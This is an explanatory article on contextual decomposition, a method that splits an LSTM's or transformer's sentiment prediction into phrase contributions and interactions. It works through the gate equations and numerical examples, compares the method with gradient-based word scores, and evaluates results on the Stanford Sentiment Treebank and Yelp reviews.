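# Contextual decomposition: splitting LSTM and transformer predictions into phrase contributions, and how the scores fare in sentiment analysis

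## Why are word scores not enough to explain a sentiment prediction?

Contextual decomposition (CD) explains a single prediction of a neural network. The user picks a phrase in the input text, and CD splits the network's output into a part that comes from that phrase alone and a part that involves the rest of the text. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced CD for long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a text one word at a time, and tried it on sentiment analysis, the task of telling whether a text expresses a favourable or unfavourable opinion. Other researchers later extended CD to more kinds of network, including transformers, the design behind current language models.

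Most earlier methods for explaining LSTMs gave each word a score. Murdoch and his co-authors objected that these scores leave out how words change one another's effect, which is what makes an LSTM more accurate than a simple word count.

### What a sentiment classifier computes

The classifiers in question take a review and return one probability for "positive" and one for "negative". Just before that last step the network has computed a single unbounded number for each class, the logit. The softmax function turns the two logits $z_+$ and $z_-$ into probabilities:

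$$p_+ = \frac{e^{z_+}}{e^{z_+} + e^{z_-}}$$

If the negative logit is 0, raising the positive logit from 0 to 2 raises the probability of the positive class from 0.5 to about 0.88, but raising it from 2 to 4 raises the probability only to about 0.98. The probability changes less as it nears 1, while contributions to the logit can add up without limit. This is one reason to explain the logit rather than the probability.

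An attribution score measures how much one piece of the input contributed to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of such scores, one per input feature, relative to a baseline input. The baseline represents absence, because crediting a word with an effect requires some idea of what the output would have been without it. The paper suggests a black picture as the baseline for images and a row of zero vectors for text. Many methods also aim for completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the output at the actual input minus the output at the baseline.

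None of these choices is neutral. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many disagreements between methods to such choices. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. This disagreement does not show which method is wrong, since the methods may measure different properties of the same network.

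### How an LSTM and a transformer combine words

An LSTM carries two vectors along the text. The cell state $c_t$ is its running store, and the hidden state $h_t$ is the filtered copy of that store which feeds into the next step. At each word the network computes three gates, vectors whose entries lie between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ shrinks the old contents of the cell, the input gate $i_t$ scales a candidate update $g_t$ before it enters the cell, and the output gate $o_t$ scales what passes from the cell to the hidden state. With $x_t$ for the vector that represents the $t$-th word, the equations are:

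$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The network learns the matrices $W$ and $V$ and the bias vectors $b$ in training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Both states start at zero. After the last word, $T$, a final matrix $W$ turns the hidden state into the logits, $W h_T$.

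Words interact through the multiplications in the fifth equation. The forget gate, which depends on the current word, multiplies a cell state built from earlier words. An early "not" also changes $h_{t-1}$, which in turn changes the gates and the candidate update when the LSTM reads "good". CD sorts these products by the words they involve.

A transformer such as BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018, keeps a vector for every word or word fragment instead of a running store, and recomputes all the vectors together in a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of information from all positions. The weights also depend on the words, so the words affect one another through products, as they do in an LSTM. To classify a review, the network computes the logits from the final vector of a special marker at the start of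 the text.

### Earlier ways of scoring words

In *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) distinguish methods that trace a prediction to training examples from those that trace it to parts of the input. Murdoch and his co-authors compared CD with four methods of the second kind, all of which work on a trained network.

Gradient times input scores a word by multiplying its vector by the slope of the output with respect to that vector. For a linear model this gives the correct score, coefficient times value. The method fails where the network's response has flattened out. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the method gives $x$ no credit for the output, even though raising $x$ from 0 produced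 it.

Integrated gradients, the method they propose instead, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the output. The method satisfies completeness in general, but it needs a baseline, which is awkward to choose for text. Murdoch and colleagues used sequences of full stops after corresponding with the method's creators, and they also had to rescale the scores within each review.

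Occlusion, also called leave-one-out, blanks out a word and measures how the output changes. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) used it on neural networks for language in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. The survey *Sequential Interpretability* (2020) describes their general method as setting part of a representation to zero and recording the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label.

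The direct forerunner of CD is the cell decomposition of Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*. It starts from the fact that the final cell state is the end of a chain of updates, one per word. The share of word $j$ in the logit of class $i$ is

$$W_i \left( o_T \odot [\tanh(c_j) - \tanh(c_{j-1})] \right)$$

The shares of all the words add up to exactly the logit because the intermediate terms cancel. (The 2017 paper writes the shares as exponentials that multiply, and labels them β and γ, which stand for something else in CD.) The simple version does not account for later forget gates, which may erase what a word added to the cell, and Murdoch and Szlam found that it flagged many irrelevant words. Their second version therefore multiplies each stored amount by all later forget gates.

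One test of the scores turned them into rules. A search collected short phrases with consistently high scores for one class, and a simple classifier then labelled each review by the highest-ranked phrase it contained. With the second version of the scores, the rules reached 76.2% accuracy on a set of film reviews, where the LSTM reached 87.3%, and 86.5% on a set of Yelp reviews, where the LSTM reached 95.3%. Rules built from gradients reached 68.0% and 65.0%, so the word scores carry some information about the network. But the phrase "witty dialogue" led the rules to call a review positive although its writer found the film deadly boring, and "is a great" did the same for a review about a great subject that Hollywood had wasted. The LSTM classified both correctly. Some of the gap is surely due to the crudeness of a classifier that stops at its first match, but in these cases the rest of the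 sentence overturns the phrase, and a list of phrases with fixed scores cannot account for that.

### "Used to be my favorite"

Murdoch and colleagues argue against word scores using a fragment of a Yelp review, "used to be my favorite". The phrase is negative even though "favorite" is a strongly positive word, with a coefficient in the 93rd percentile in a linear model of the same reviews. But when applied to the LSTM, all four earlier methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Contextual decomposition (CD) gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one. They report a similar pattern for "not worth the time", and attribute it to the older scores including the sentiment of the surrounding document in an unspecified way.

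The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the linear coefficient describes how "favorite" behaves across thousands of reviews, not what the LSTM does with it in this one. The negative score may also correctly measure the effect of occlusion, since blanking "favorite" in "used to be my favorite" removes the complaint too, and the output may well become more positive. The example does show that a single score per word combines the word's own effect with how the context changes that effect, and a reader can't separate the two.

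Word scores cannot account for negation if each word has one fixed score and a phrase's score is the sum of its words' scores. "Good" is positive and "not good" is negative, so "not" would need a negative score large enough to outweigh "good". But "bad" is negative and "not bad" is positive, so "not" would also need a positive score large enough to outweigh "bad".

The four methods avoid this contradiction because they compute new scores for each sentence, so "not" can be negative in one sentence and positive in another. But the sum of the word scores still doesn't show how "not" changes the meaning of "good". If "not good" has a total of −2, the scores for "not" and "good" could be −3 and +1, −2 and 0, or −1 and −1. The interaction score of a phrase can be defined as the phrase's score minus the scores of its parts. It is always zero for methods that add word scores to get phrase scores,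 whatever the network has computed. Murdoch and colleagues had to add word scores for gradient times input, integrated gradients and cell decomposition. Of the earlier methods, only occlusion can produce a non-zero interaction score, because it can blank a whole phrase at once.

Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of the same difficulty that involves no language. The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ rises from 0 to 1 when the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits the whole rise to $x_1$, while a rival method from the economics of cost sharing credits half to each input. The paper calls the preference for either method "somewhat subjective", which seems right, because the rise needed both inputs and neither pair of scores reflects that.

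In *Non-Compositionality in Sentiment*, Dankers and Lucas (2023) collected human ratings for 259 phrases from film reviews, each made of two shorter phrases. They swapped one half at a time for an alternative of the same grammatical type and similar sentiment, then measured how far the original's rating differed from the ratings of the variants. On a seven-point scale, the difference exceeded one point for only 67 of the 259 phrases. It was largest when one half was positive and the other negative, and figurative language was over-represented among the extreme cases. "All the excitement of eating oatmeal" was rated three points lower than its variants. RoBERTa, a transformer closely related to BERT, also did worse on the 67 phrases. Its larger version had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.37 on them, against 0.47 on the full set. Most of the phrases were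 therefore predictable from their parts, but this does not mean that adding up word scores would predict their sentiment. A negation that reverses its object in the usual way counts as regular on this measure, so sums of word scores may well fail on more phrases than these 67.

### The two review collections

Most tests of phrase scores use the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), because people labeled every phrase in it as well as every sentence. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced the dataset, which is built from excerpts of Rotten Tomatoes film reviews. A parser broke 11,855 sentences into 215,154 distinct nested phrases, from single words up to whole sentences. Three paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each phrase, using a slider with 25 positions that ran from "very negative" to "very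 positive" and started at neutral. Each task showed ten phrases picked at random.

The workers who rated phrases for SST did not see the sentences the phrases came from. The sample task in the paper's supplement shows items such as "No worse" and "have that French realism" without context. An SST label therefore records how readers judge a phrase in isolation. That suits a method meant to measure what a phrase contributes by itself, but the label cannot show what the phrase does in a given sentence, for people or for a network. The labels are also noisy. The average variance among the ratings was 9.7, a spread of about three positions on the slider, and a large share of the phrases came out neutral.

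Yelp polarity, the other collection, has much longer texts and no phrase labels. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) introduced it in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*. They used reviews released by Yelp and sorted them into two classes by the reviewer's star rating, with 280,000 training and 19,000 test reviews in each class. They describe one and two stars as negative and "3 and 4" as positive, whereas Murdoch and colleagues describe four and five stars as positive. Murdoch and colleagues' description appears to be right. In *Fix definition of positive/negative*, a discussion on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, Davidg707 matched the test reviews against a version that keeps the star ratings and found only four- and five-star reviews in the positive class, with three-star reviews left out.

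Simple models already do well on both collections. In the 2018 experiments, the LSTM classified 87.2% of SST reviews correctly, compared with 83.2% for a logistic regression on single words. On Yelp, the LSTM misclassified 4.6% of reviews, compared with 5.7% for a logistic regression that also used short word sequences.

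## How does contextual decomposition split an LSTM's output?

CD runs the trained LSTM over the text again and keeps two vectors where the network keeps one. The weights and the prediction stay as they were. Suppose the chosen phrase covers words $q$ to $r$ of a text with $T$ words. At every word $t$, Murdoch and colleagues write the hidden state and the cell state as sums:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$
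$$c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

The phrase part $\beta_t$ should hold what the phrase contributes by itself. The rest, $\gamma_t$, holds everything that involves other input, including effects that arise only when the phrase and another word occur together. The LSTM's states start at zero, so all four vectors do as well. CD then needs a rule for computing the four vectors at word $t$ from the four at word $t-1$.

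In a purely linear network the rule would be trivial, because each matrix could act on $\beta$ and $\gamma$ separately. But an LSTM's gates apply $\sigma$ or tanh to a sum, and the tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanhs. The cell update also multiplies vectors that already mix the phrase with other words. CD handles the nonlinear functions with an averaging rule, and the products by expanding them and sorting the terms.

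### Dividing a gate into shares

With the previous hidden state in two parts, the input gate is a function of four terms:

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i \beta_{t-1} + V_i \gamma_{t-1} + b_i)$$

They come from the current word, the phrase part, the rest and the bias. CD looks for four shares that add up to the gate:

$$i_t = i^x + i^\beta + i^\gamma + i^b$$

It does the same for the forget gate $f_t$ and the candidate update $g_t$. (The 2018 paper writes $L_\sigma(W_i x_t)$ for what appears here as $i^x$, and so on, where $L$ stands for linearisation.)

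One way to get such shares is to add the terms one at a time and credit each with the change it causes. Murdoch and Szlam's older cell decomposition did this with words, in the order of the text. But the terms inside a gate have no natural order, and a term's share can depend heavily on when it is added. Suppose the terms inside a tanh are 1 and −2. If the 1 is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 0.76. If it is added second, it raises the output from tanh(−2) = −0.96 to tanh(−1) = −0.76, a change of only 0.20.

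CD averages over all orderings. For $N$ terms $y_1, \dots, y_N$, let $B_\pi(k)$ be the set of terms that come before $y_k$ in the ordering $\pi$. The share of $y_k$ is then

$$L_{\tanh}(y_k) = \frac{1}{N!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ \tanh\Big(y_k + \sum_{j \in B_\pi(k)} y_j\Big) - \tanh\Big(\sum_{j \in B_\pi(k)} y_j\Big) \right]$$

With two terms there are only two orderings, and the formula shrinks to

$$L_{\tanh}(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\right]$$

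For the terms 1 and −2 this gives:

| Ordering | Share of 1 | Share of −2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 first | 0.76 | −1.52 | −0.76 |
| −2 first | 0.20 | −0.96 | −0.76 |
| Average | 0.48 | −1.24 | −0.76 |

The shares add up to tanh(−1), as they should. The share of −1.24 is outside the range of tanh, which never goes below −1. A share is only a term in the sum, so it need not be a value the network could produce. Likewise, a share of a gate can be negative even though the gate itself lies between 0 and 1.

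This average is called the Shapley value in game theory, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are the terms, and the winnings of any group of terms are the tanh of their sum. Two equal terms get equal shares, and a term of zero gets nothing. Murdoch and colleagues call their rule an approximation to Shapley values, though it is exact for a single tanh. It becomes approximate when CD multiplies the shares and passes them on to the next word, since nothing guarantees that the result equals the phrase's Shapley value in the whole network. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMS Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, therefore describe CD as a set of separate Shapley decompositions of the gates. Decomposing the gates separately takes much less computation, because four terms in a gate have only sixteen subsets, while exact Shapley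 values for the words of a 20-word sentence would require the LSTM's output on more than a million subsets.

### Why the bias comes first

The sigmoid needs one more step. Since tanh(0) is 0, the credits from adding terms, starting from zero, add up to the full tanh output. But $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, so the credits for a sigmoid add up to the gate minus 0.5. The gate then multiplies another vector, so without the extra step, half of that vector would be assigned to neither part.

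Murdoch and colleagues report better results from keeping only the orderings in which the bias comes first. They do not mention the missing 0.5, but with the bias first, it is natural to include it in the bias's share. The bias then gets $\sigma(b)$ instead of $\sigma(b) - 0.5$, and the other terms share the change from $\sigma(b)$ to the final value. With a word term of 1, a rest term of −2 and a bias of 0, the word gets 0.19, the rest gets −0.42 and the bias gets 0.50. They add up to 0.27, which is $\sigma(-1)$. Without the extra 0.5, the total would be −0.23.

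The code confirms this reading, since it sets the bias share to the activation of the bias alone and splits what remains between the phrase and the rest of the input. This version of the CD program is in *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020), a repository from INK Lab, a research group at the University of Southern California, and carries a 2018 copyright notice in Murdoch's name. The lab adapted the program for its own experiments, so any differences from the paper may not have been in the 2018 code.

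One difference between the program and the paper is how they treat the current word. The paper gives the word its own share, separate from the share of the phrase part carried over from earlier words. The program first adds the word's term to the phrase's term, or to the rest's term if the word lies outside the phrase, and then splits the gate using three terms instead of four. This can change the numbers, even though inside the phrase the two shares always end up in the same places. Suppose that inside a tanh the word contributes 1, the phrase part 1, the rest −2 and the bias nothing. The word and the phrase part get a combined 1.15 when split separately, but 0.96 when merged into a single term of 2. With the rest's share included, both versions add up to the correct total of 0, and the averaging rule gives no reason to prefer either.

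Putting the bias first also makes its share independent of the other terms, so for a given gate it is the same at every word of every text. This matters once the phrase has ended.

### Sorting the products

The cell update is $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$. Multiplying the forget gate's four shares by the old cell state's two parts gives eight products, and multiplying the input gate's four shares by the candidate update's four shares gives sixteen more. CD assigns each of the 24 products to either the phrase part or the rest.

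A product goes to the phrase part if at least one of its factors comes from the phrase and the other comes from the phrase or from a bias. All other products go to the rest. The current word counts as part of the phrase when $q \le t \le r$ and as other input when it lies outside. At a word inside the phrase, the old cell contents therefore divide into

$$\beta^f_t = (f^x + f^\beta + f^b) \odot \beta^c_{t-1}$$
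$$\gamma^f_t = f^\gamma \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + f_t \odot \gamma^c_{t-1}$$

and the new contents into

$$\beta^u_t = (i^x + i^\beta + i^b) \odot (g^x + g^\beta + g^b) - i^b \odot g^b$$
$$\gamma^u_t = i^\gamma \odot g_t + (i^x + i^\beta + i^b) \odot g^\gamma + i^b \odot g^b$$

The superscript $f$ marks what the forget gate keeps from the old cell state, and $u$ marks what the update adds. The two parts of the new cell state are the sums $\beta^c_t = \beta^f_t + \beta^u_t$ and $\gamma^c_t = \gamma^f_t + \gamma^u_t$.

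A single entry of the update makes this concrete. Let the input gate have the shares 0.3 for the word, 0.1 for the phrase part, −0.1 for the rest and 0.5 for the bias, so that the gate is 0.8. Let the candidate update have the shares 0.4, 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 in the same order, which add up to 0.2. The product is 0.16, and it consists of sixteen pieces:

| Input gate ↓ / candidate → | Word (0.4) | Phrase part (0.2) | Rest (−0.5) | Bias (0.1) |
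|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Word (0.3)** | 0.12 | 0.06 | −0.15 | 0.03 |
| **Phrase part (0.1)** | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| **Rest (−0.1)** | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Bias (0.5)** | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.25 | 0.05 |

If the current word belongs to the phrase, the phrase part takes the eight pieces that don't involve the rest and aren't a product of two biases, which add up to 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.58. The other eight pieces go to the rest and add up to −0.42. Each part is much larger in magnitude than the 0.16 that the LSTM adds to its cell, because the two largely cancel. The phrase part can therefore be large even when the network's state changes little, since the contribution of the surrounding words can offset it.

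The −0.15 piece in the top row shows how CD handles interactions. The current word opens the input gate and the earlier context supplies negative content, so the product depends on both. CD assigns all of it to the rest, because the phrase part is supposed to contain only what the phrase does by itself. One could also divide such products equally or assign them to the phrase. Saphra and Lopez note that later work proposed other allocations.

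When the current word lies outside the phrase, its shares change sides:

$$\beta^f_t = (f^\beta + f^b) \odot \beta^c_{t-1}$$
$$\gamma^f_t = (f^x + f^\gamma) \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + f_t \odot \gamma^c_{t-1}$$
$$\beta^u_t = (i^\beta + i^b) \odot (g^\beta + g^b) - i^b \odot g^b$$
$$\gamma^u_t = (i^x + i^\gamma) \odot g_t + (i^\beta + i^b) \odot (g^x + g^\gamma) + i^b \odot g^b$$

In the example, the phrase part then keeps only 0.02, 0.01 and 0.10, a total of 0.13, and the rest gets 0.03.

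These rules keep the phrase part at exactly zero until the phrase starts, because the previous phrase part is zero, a zero term gets a zero share, and every product in $\beta^f_t$ and $\beta^u_t$ contains at least one zero share. At the first word of the phrase, only three products enter the phrase part: $i^x \odot g^x$, $i^x \odot g^b$ and $i^b \odot g^x$.

### The product of two biases

Murdoch and colleagues assign the product of a phrase term and a bias to the phrase part, but not the product of the two biases, $i^b \odot g^b$. They do not argue for this exclusion, but the likely reason is that no word influences the product of the biases. The LSTM adds this same product to its cell at every step, even when all the word vectors are zero, so it would be odd to attribute it to the phrase. If CD gave the product to the phrase part at every step, the phrase part would also start to grow before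 the phrase began.

Unlike the paper, INK Lab's program assigns the product of the biases to the phrase part inside the phrase, which raises the phrase part from 0.58 to 0.63 in the numerical example. Outside the phrase, the program assigns the product to the rest, as the paper does.

Each rule meets an expectation that the other doesn't. Under the paper's rule, a blank word (one whose vector is zero) at the start of a text has a score of exactly zero. Under the program's rule it has a non-zero score, and a longer phrase collects more of these constant amounts whatever its words are. When the phrase is the entire text, one would expect it to get the whole logit, since nothing else influences the prediction. Under the program's rule it does, apart from a bias in the output layer. Under the paper's rule it generally doesn't, because the products of biases accumulate in the part not credited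 to the phrase. No rule can meet both expectations in all cases, because a text made only of blank words generally has a non-zero logit, and the phrase that covers it would need a score equal to both zero and the whole logit.

### From the cell state to the hidden state

The last step of the LSTM is $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$. CD splits the tanh with the two-term formula and multiplies both shares by the output gate as it stands:

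$$\beta_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\beta^c_t)$$
$$\gamma_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\gamma^c_t)$$

By the logic of the other gates, $o_t$ should also have shares, and the phrase part should keep only the products without other input. Inside the phrase that would give

$$\beta_t = (o^x + o^\beta + o^b) \odot L_{\tanh}(\beta^c_t)$$

with everything else in the rest. Murdoch and colleagues say that they could have split the output gate in this way but found that it did not improve the results. INK Lab's program still contains the lines for it, commented out, while the code for a later variant in the same repository does split the gate.

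The decision is based on how the scores performed, not on the definition of the phrase part. As a result, the phrase part is not strictly free of the context, because the output gate depends on all the words read so far. The shares from the averaging rule add more context.

### Do the parts add up?

The two parts add up to the hidden state and the cell state at every word, by induction. At the start everything is zero, so the sums hold. Suppose they hold at word $t-1$. The averaging rule splits each gate into shares that add up to the gate, and each of the 24 products goes to exactly one part, so $\beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t = c_t$. The shares of the tanh add up to $\tanh(c_t)$, and multiplying them by the output gate gives $\beta_t + \gamma_t = h_t$.

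A count of the products confirms it:

| | Forget step: phrase part | Forget step: rest | Update: phrase part | Update: rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word inside the phrase | 3 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Word outside the phrase | 2 | 6 | 3 | 13 |

Both rows contain 8 products for the forget step and 16 for the update.

The general formulas in the paper's appendix fail this check as printed. Murdoch and colleagues combine the two cases into one set of equations with indicators, factors that are 1 when a condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the equation for $\gamma^f_t$, the product of the current word's share and the old phrase part, $f^x \odot \beta^c_{t-1}$, has the condition "$t > q, t < r$". That condition selects the interior of the phrase, where the same product already belongs to $\beta^f_t$. For a phrase that covers words 4 to 6 of a ten-word text, the equations would count the product twice at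 word 5 and omit it from word 7 onwards. The condition should be "$t < q$ or $t > r$", which matches the appendix's description of the words outside the phrase in the sentence before the equations.

The equation for $\gamma^u_t$ has the condition "$t < q, t > r$". The comma has to mean "and" in the other condition, but here it must mean "or", because no word can satisfy both inequalities. With both conditions corrected, the appendix agrees with the rules above, and INK Lab's program also assigns every word outside the phrase to the rest. These are almost certainly misprints and not errors in the experiments, but someone who programs the method from the appendix as printed will get parts that don't add up to the LSTM's output.

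Saphra and Lopez measured the discrepancy between the sum of the parts and the actual logits in their own LSTMs, and it averaged less than one part in 100,000. They treat it as a small approximation error, but by the argument above it should vanish in exact arithmetic, so computer rounding is the more likely cause. CD may also assign credit to the wrong part, which they treat as a separate kind of error. Checking the sum can reveal a bug but can't detect this second error, because a program that gave a random share to the phrase and the remainder to everything else would also add up perfectly.

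### The phrase score and the interaction score

Because the final matrix $W$ acts linearly on the hidden state, the logits divide into $W\beta_T$ and $W\gamma_T$. The phrase score for class $j$ is the phrase part's contribution to the logit of that class:

$$s_j = W_j \beta_T$$

A two-class sentiment classifier gives each phrase two scores. Murdoch and colleagues subtracted one from the other to get a single number for their figures. They observed that the difference carried nearly the same information as either score alone, up to a factor of two, which suggests that a phrase raises one class's score by about as much as it lowers the other's. In INK Lab's program, the output layer also has a bias that belongs to neither part of the decomposition. According to a comment in the code, the two sets of scores should add up to the LSTM's output minus this bias.

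The paper compares the phrase score to a coefficient in a logistic regression. The comparison is partly right, because the odds of the positive class are the exponential of the difference between the two logits. A phrase whose positive score exceeds its negative score by 2 therefore multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4, as long as the rest of each logit stays fixed. In a logistic regression, deleting the word would lower the odds by that same factor, but an LSTM's phrase score doesn't predict the effect of deletion, because deleting the phrase also changes the rest, which contains all the products between the phrase and other words.

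In symbols, the interaction score of a phrase made up of two smaller phrases, $A$ and $B$, is

$$I(A, B) = s(AB) - s(A) - s(B)$$

For "not good" this requires three runs of CD on the same sentence, with "not good", "not" and "good" as the phrase. If the scores were −2.0, −0.4 and 1.3, the interaction score would be −2.0 + 0.4 − 1.3 = −2.9. (The numbers are invented.)

The interaction score can be nonzero because of the sorting rule. When the LSTM processes "good", its input gate depends partly on the earlier "not", and this part of the gate multiplies the content that "good" supplies. If the phrase is "not good", both factors come from the phrase, so the product counts towards its score. If the phrase is "not" or "good" alone, one factor comes from outside the phrase, so the product goes to the rest and adds to neither word's score. Murdoch and colleagues compare the interaction score to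 the extra coefficient that a linear model might give to a word sequence, on top of the coefficients for the single words.

However, the interaction score reflects more than these products. Some of the difference between $s(AB)$ and the sum of the parts arises because the averaging rule gives different shares when terms move from the rest to the phrase part, as the example with 1.15 and 0.96 showed, and because the unsplit output gate scales everything that comes out.

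Saphra and Lopez turned the same subtraction into a measure of how strongly two groups of words depend on each other. They take the phrase parts of the hidden state in place of the scores and divide by the size of the combined phrase part:

$$DI(A, B) = \frac{\lVert \beta_{AB} - (\beta_A + \beta_B) \rVert}{\lVert \beta_{AB} \rVert}$$

The result is never negative, so it shows how much two words interact but not whether the interaction makes a sentence more favourable. In LSTMs trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia text, the measure was higher for words that stood close together. Among pairs the same distance apart in the sentence, it generally fell as the words got further apart in the grammatical structure. CD uses no information about grammar, so this is some evidence that the subtraction reflects how the network combines words.

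### What happens after the phrase has ended

The phrase part keeps changing after word $r$. As the LSTM processes the remaining words, CD updates all four vectors with the rules for words outside the phrase. The phrase part can still grow because it feeds into the gates and the candidate update at later words through $V_i \beta_{t-1}$ and $V_g \beta_{t-1}$. CD counts these later effects toward the phrase's contribution when they come from the phrase alone.

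CD's treatment of the forget gate can give a phrase a large score in a cell-state entry that the LSTM has almost erased. Suppose an entry is 1 and belongs entirely to the phrase, and a later word brings the forget gate down to 0.05. Say this gate value splits into 0.70 from the bias, 0.10 from the phrase part, −0.60 from the new word and −0.15 from the rest of the context. CD assigns the bias and phrase shares to the phrase part, which becomes 0.80, and the other two shares to the context part, which becomes −0.75. The two parts add up to the correct new cell state, 0.05, but each is much larger in size than that total.

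CD can therefore give praise a favourable score even though the reviewer later takes it back. The second version of the older cell decomposition, which applied later forget gates in full, would have left the phrase with 0.05. Which number describes the phrase better depends on the question, because 0.05 is what remains of the phrase in the network's state, while 0.80 estimates what would have remained without the effect of other words.

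The estimate has a weakness because the bias's share of the forget gate, $\sigma(b_f)$, is constant. If one ignores the feedback through the gates, each later word multiplies the phrase part of a cell entry by this share, whatever the word is. With a share of 0.9, about 59% of that part is left after five words and 12% after twenty. With a share of 0.5, only about 0.1% is left after ten. The LSTM itself may have kept the entry intact over the same stretch, because the words it read held the forget gate open. CD then credits the preserved amount to the rest, as an interaction. A phrase near the beginning of a long review may therefore get a smaller score than the same phrase near the end, even if the network retains both equally well. The size of this effect in practice depends on the network's learned biases and on the feedback. Saphra and Lopez avoided much of the problem by reading the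 hidden state at the last word of the groups they were comparing. A sentiment classifier, however, predicts at the end of the text, so the phrase score has to be taken there.

### The cost of a score

INK Lab's program goes through the whole text once per phrase, because the split depends on which words the phrase contains. At each word, it multiplies the recurrent matrices by two vectors, where the LSTM multiplies them by one, and evaluates each activation function a few more times. The words in a phrase don't have to be adjacent, so the program can treat "not" and a "good" four words later as one phrase with the same amount of computation.

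Scoring one phrase takes little compute, but a text of $T$ words contains $T(T+1)/2$ unbroken phrases. That is 820 phrases for 40 words and 12,880 for 160 words, the average length of a Yelp review. Each run also takes longer on a longer text, so the total work of scoring every phrase grows with the cube of the length. Scoring only the phrases in a parse tree takes much less work, since a binary tree over 40 words has only 79 nodes. An efficient program could also skip the words before the phrase and start from the LSTM's ordinary states, because the phrase part is zero up to that point. In the 2018 experiments, Murdoch and colleagues limited their Yelp results to a random sample of texts with at most 40 words, for computational reasons, but they do not say which of the five methods required the limit.

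## What did the first experiments on film and restaurant reviews show?

Murdoch and colleagues ran five experiments with CD, using one LSTM trained on SST and another on Yelp reviews. They compared CD's scores with the coefficients of a linear model in two experiments and with SST's human labels in two others. In the fifth, they listed phrases with similar vectors for the reader to judge. According to the paper, CD beat the four older methods in every comparison except word scores on Yelp.

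### The networks and the linear models

The SST network used 300-entry word vectors and a 168-entry hidden state, sizes taken from earlier work by Tai, Socher and Manning. The vectors started from GloVe, a published collection that places words with similar uses close together. Training adjusted them and stopped early based on validation results. Murdoch and colleagues did little tuning because they wanted to explain ordinary networks, not reach record accuracy. The SST network classified 87.2% of reviews correctly, four percentage points more than the linear model it was compared with, and the Yelp network beat its linear model by about one point.

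The linear model for SST adds up the vectors of a review's words and passes the sum through a single linear layer, so a word's coefficient is its vector multiplied by that layer's weights. Like the LSTM's word vectors, these started from GloVe. Training changes a rare word's vector very little, so the two models may treat the word alike because they began with the same vector. This probably explains some of the agreement between them.

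The Yelp results cover only reviews of at most 40 words, and the researchers excluded about 6% of those because integrated gradients gave unusable numbers. The results are therefore weak evidence of how any of the methods handles a review of typical length.

### Word scores against linear coefficients

For each word in the validation set, the simplest experiment pairs the score that a method extracts from the LSTM with the word's coefficient in the linear model. The Pearson correlation between the two is 1 if all the pairs lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

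| Method | SST | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 |
| Occlusion | 0.510 | 0.358 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 |
| CD | 0.758 | 0.520 |

CD leads narrowly on SST. Squaring the correlations gives 0.57 for CD and 0.52 for integrated gradients, so a straight line accounts for a little over half of the variation for each. On Yelp, the squared correlation is only 0.27 for CD and slightly higher, 0.31, for cell decomposition. The paper gives no margins of error, and its results come from one LSTM per dataset, so another training run might well reverse correlation gaps of 0.03 or 0.04.

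Murdoch and colleagues justify comparing word scores with logistic regression coefficients by pointing out that people generally trust the coefficients of an accurate model, and that in sentiment analysis these coefficients rank words sensibly. But a higher correlation isn't always better. The LSTM is more accurate than the linear model because it treats some words differently, and a perfect explanation of the LSTM would include those differences. A word's linear coefficient is also the same in every sentence, so the correlation falls when a method correctly gives the word different scores in different contexts. The test therefore favours methods that leave out the context, as CD tries to do. It works as a basic check that the word scores are sensible, and the paper uses it that way.

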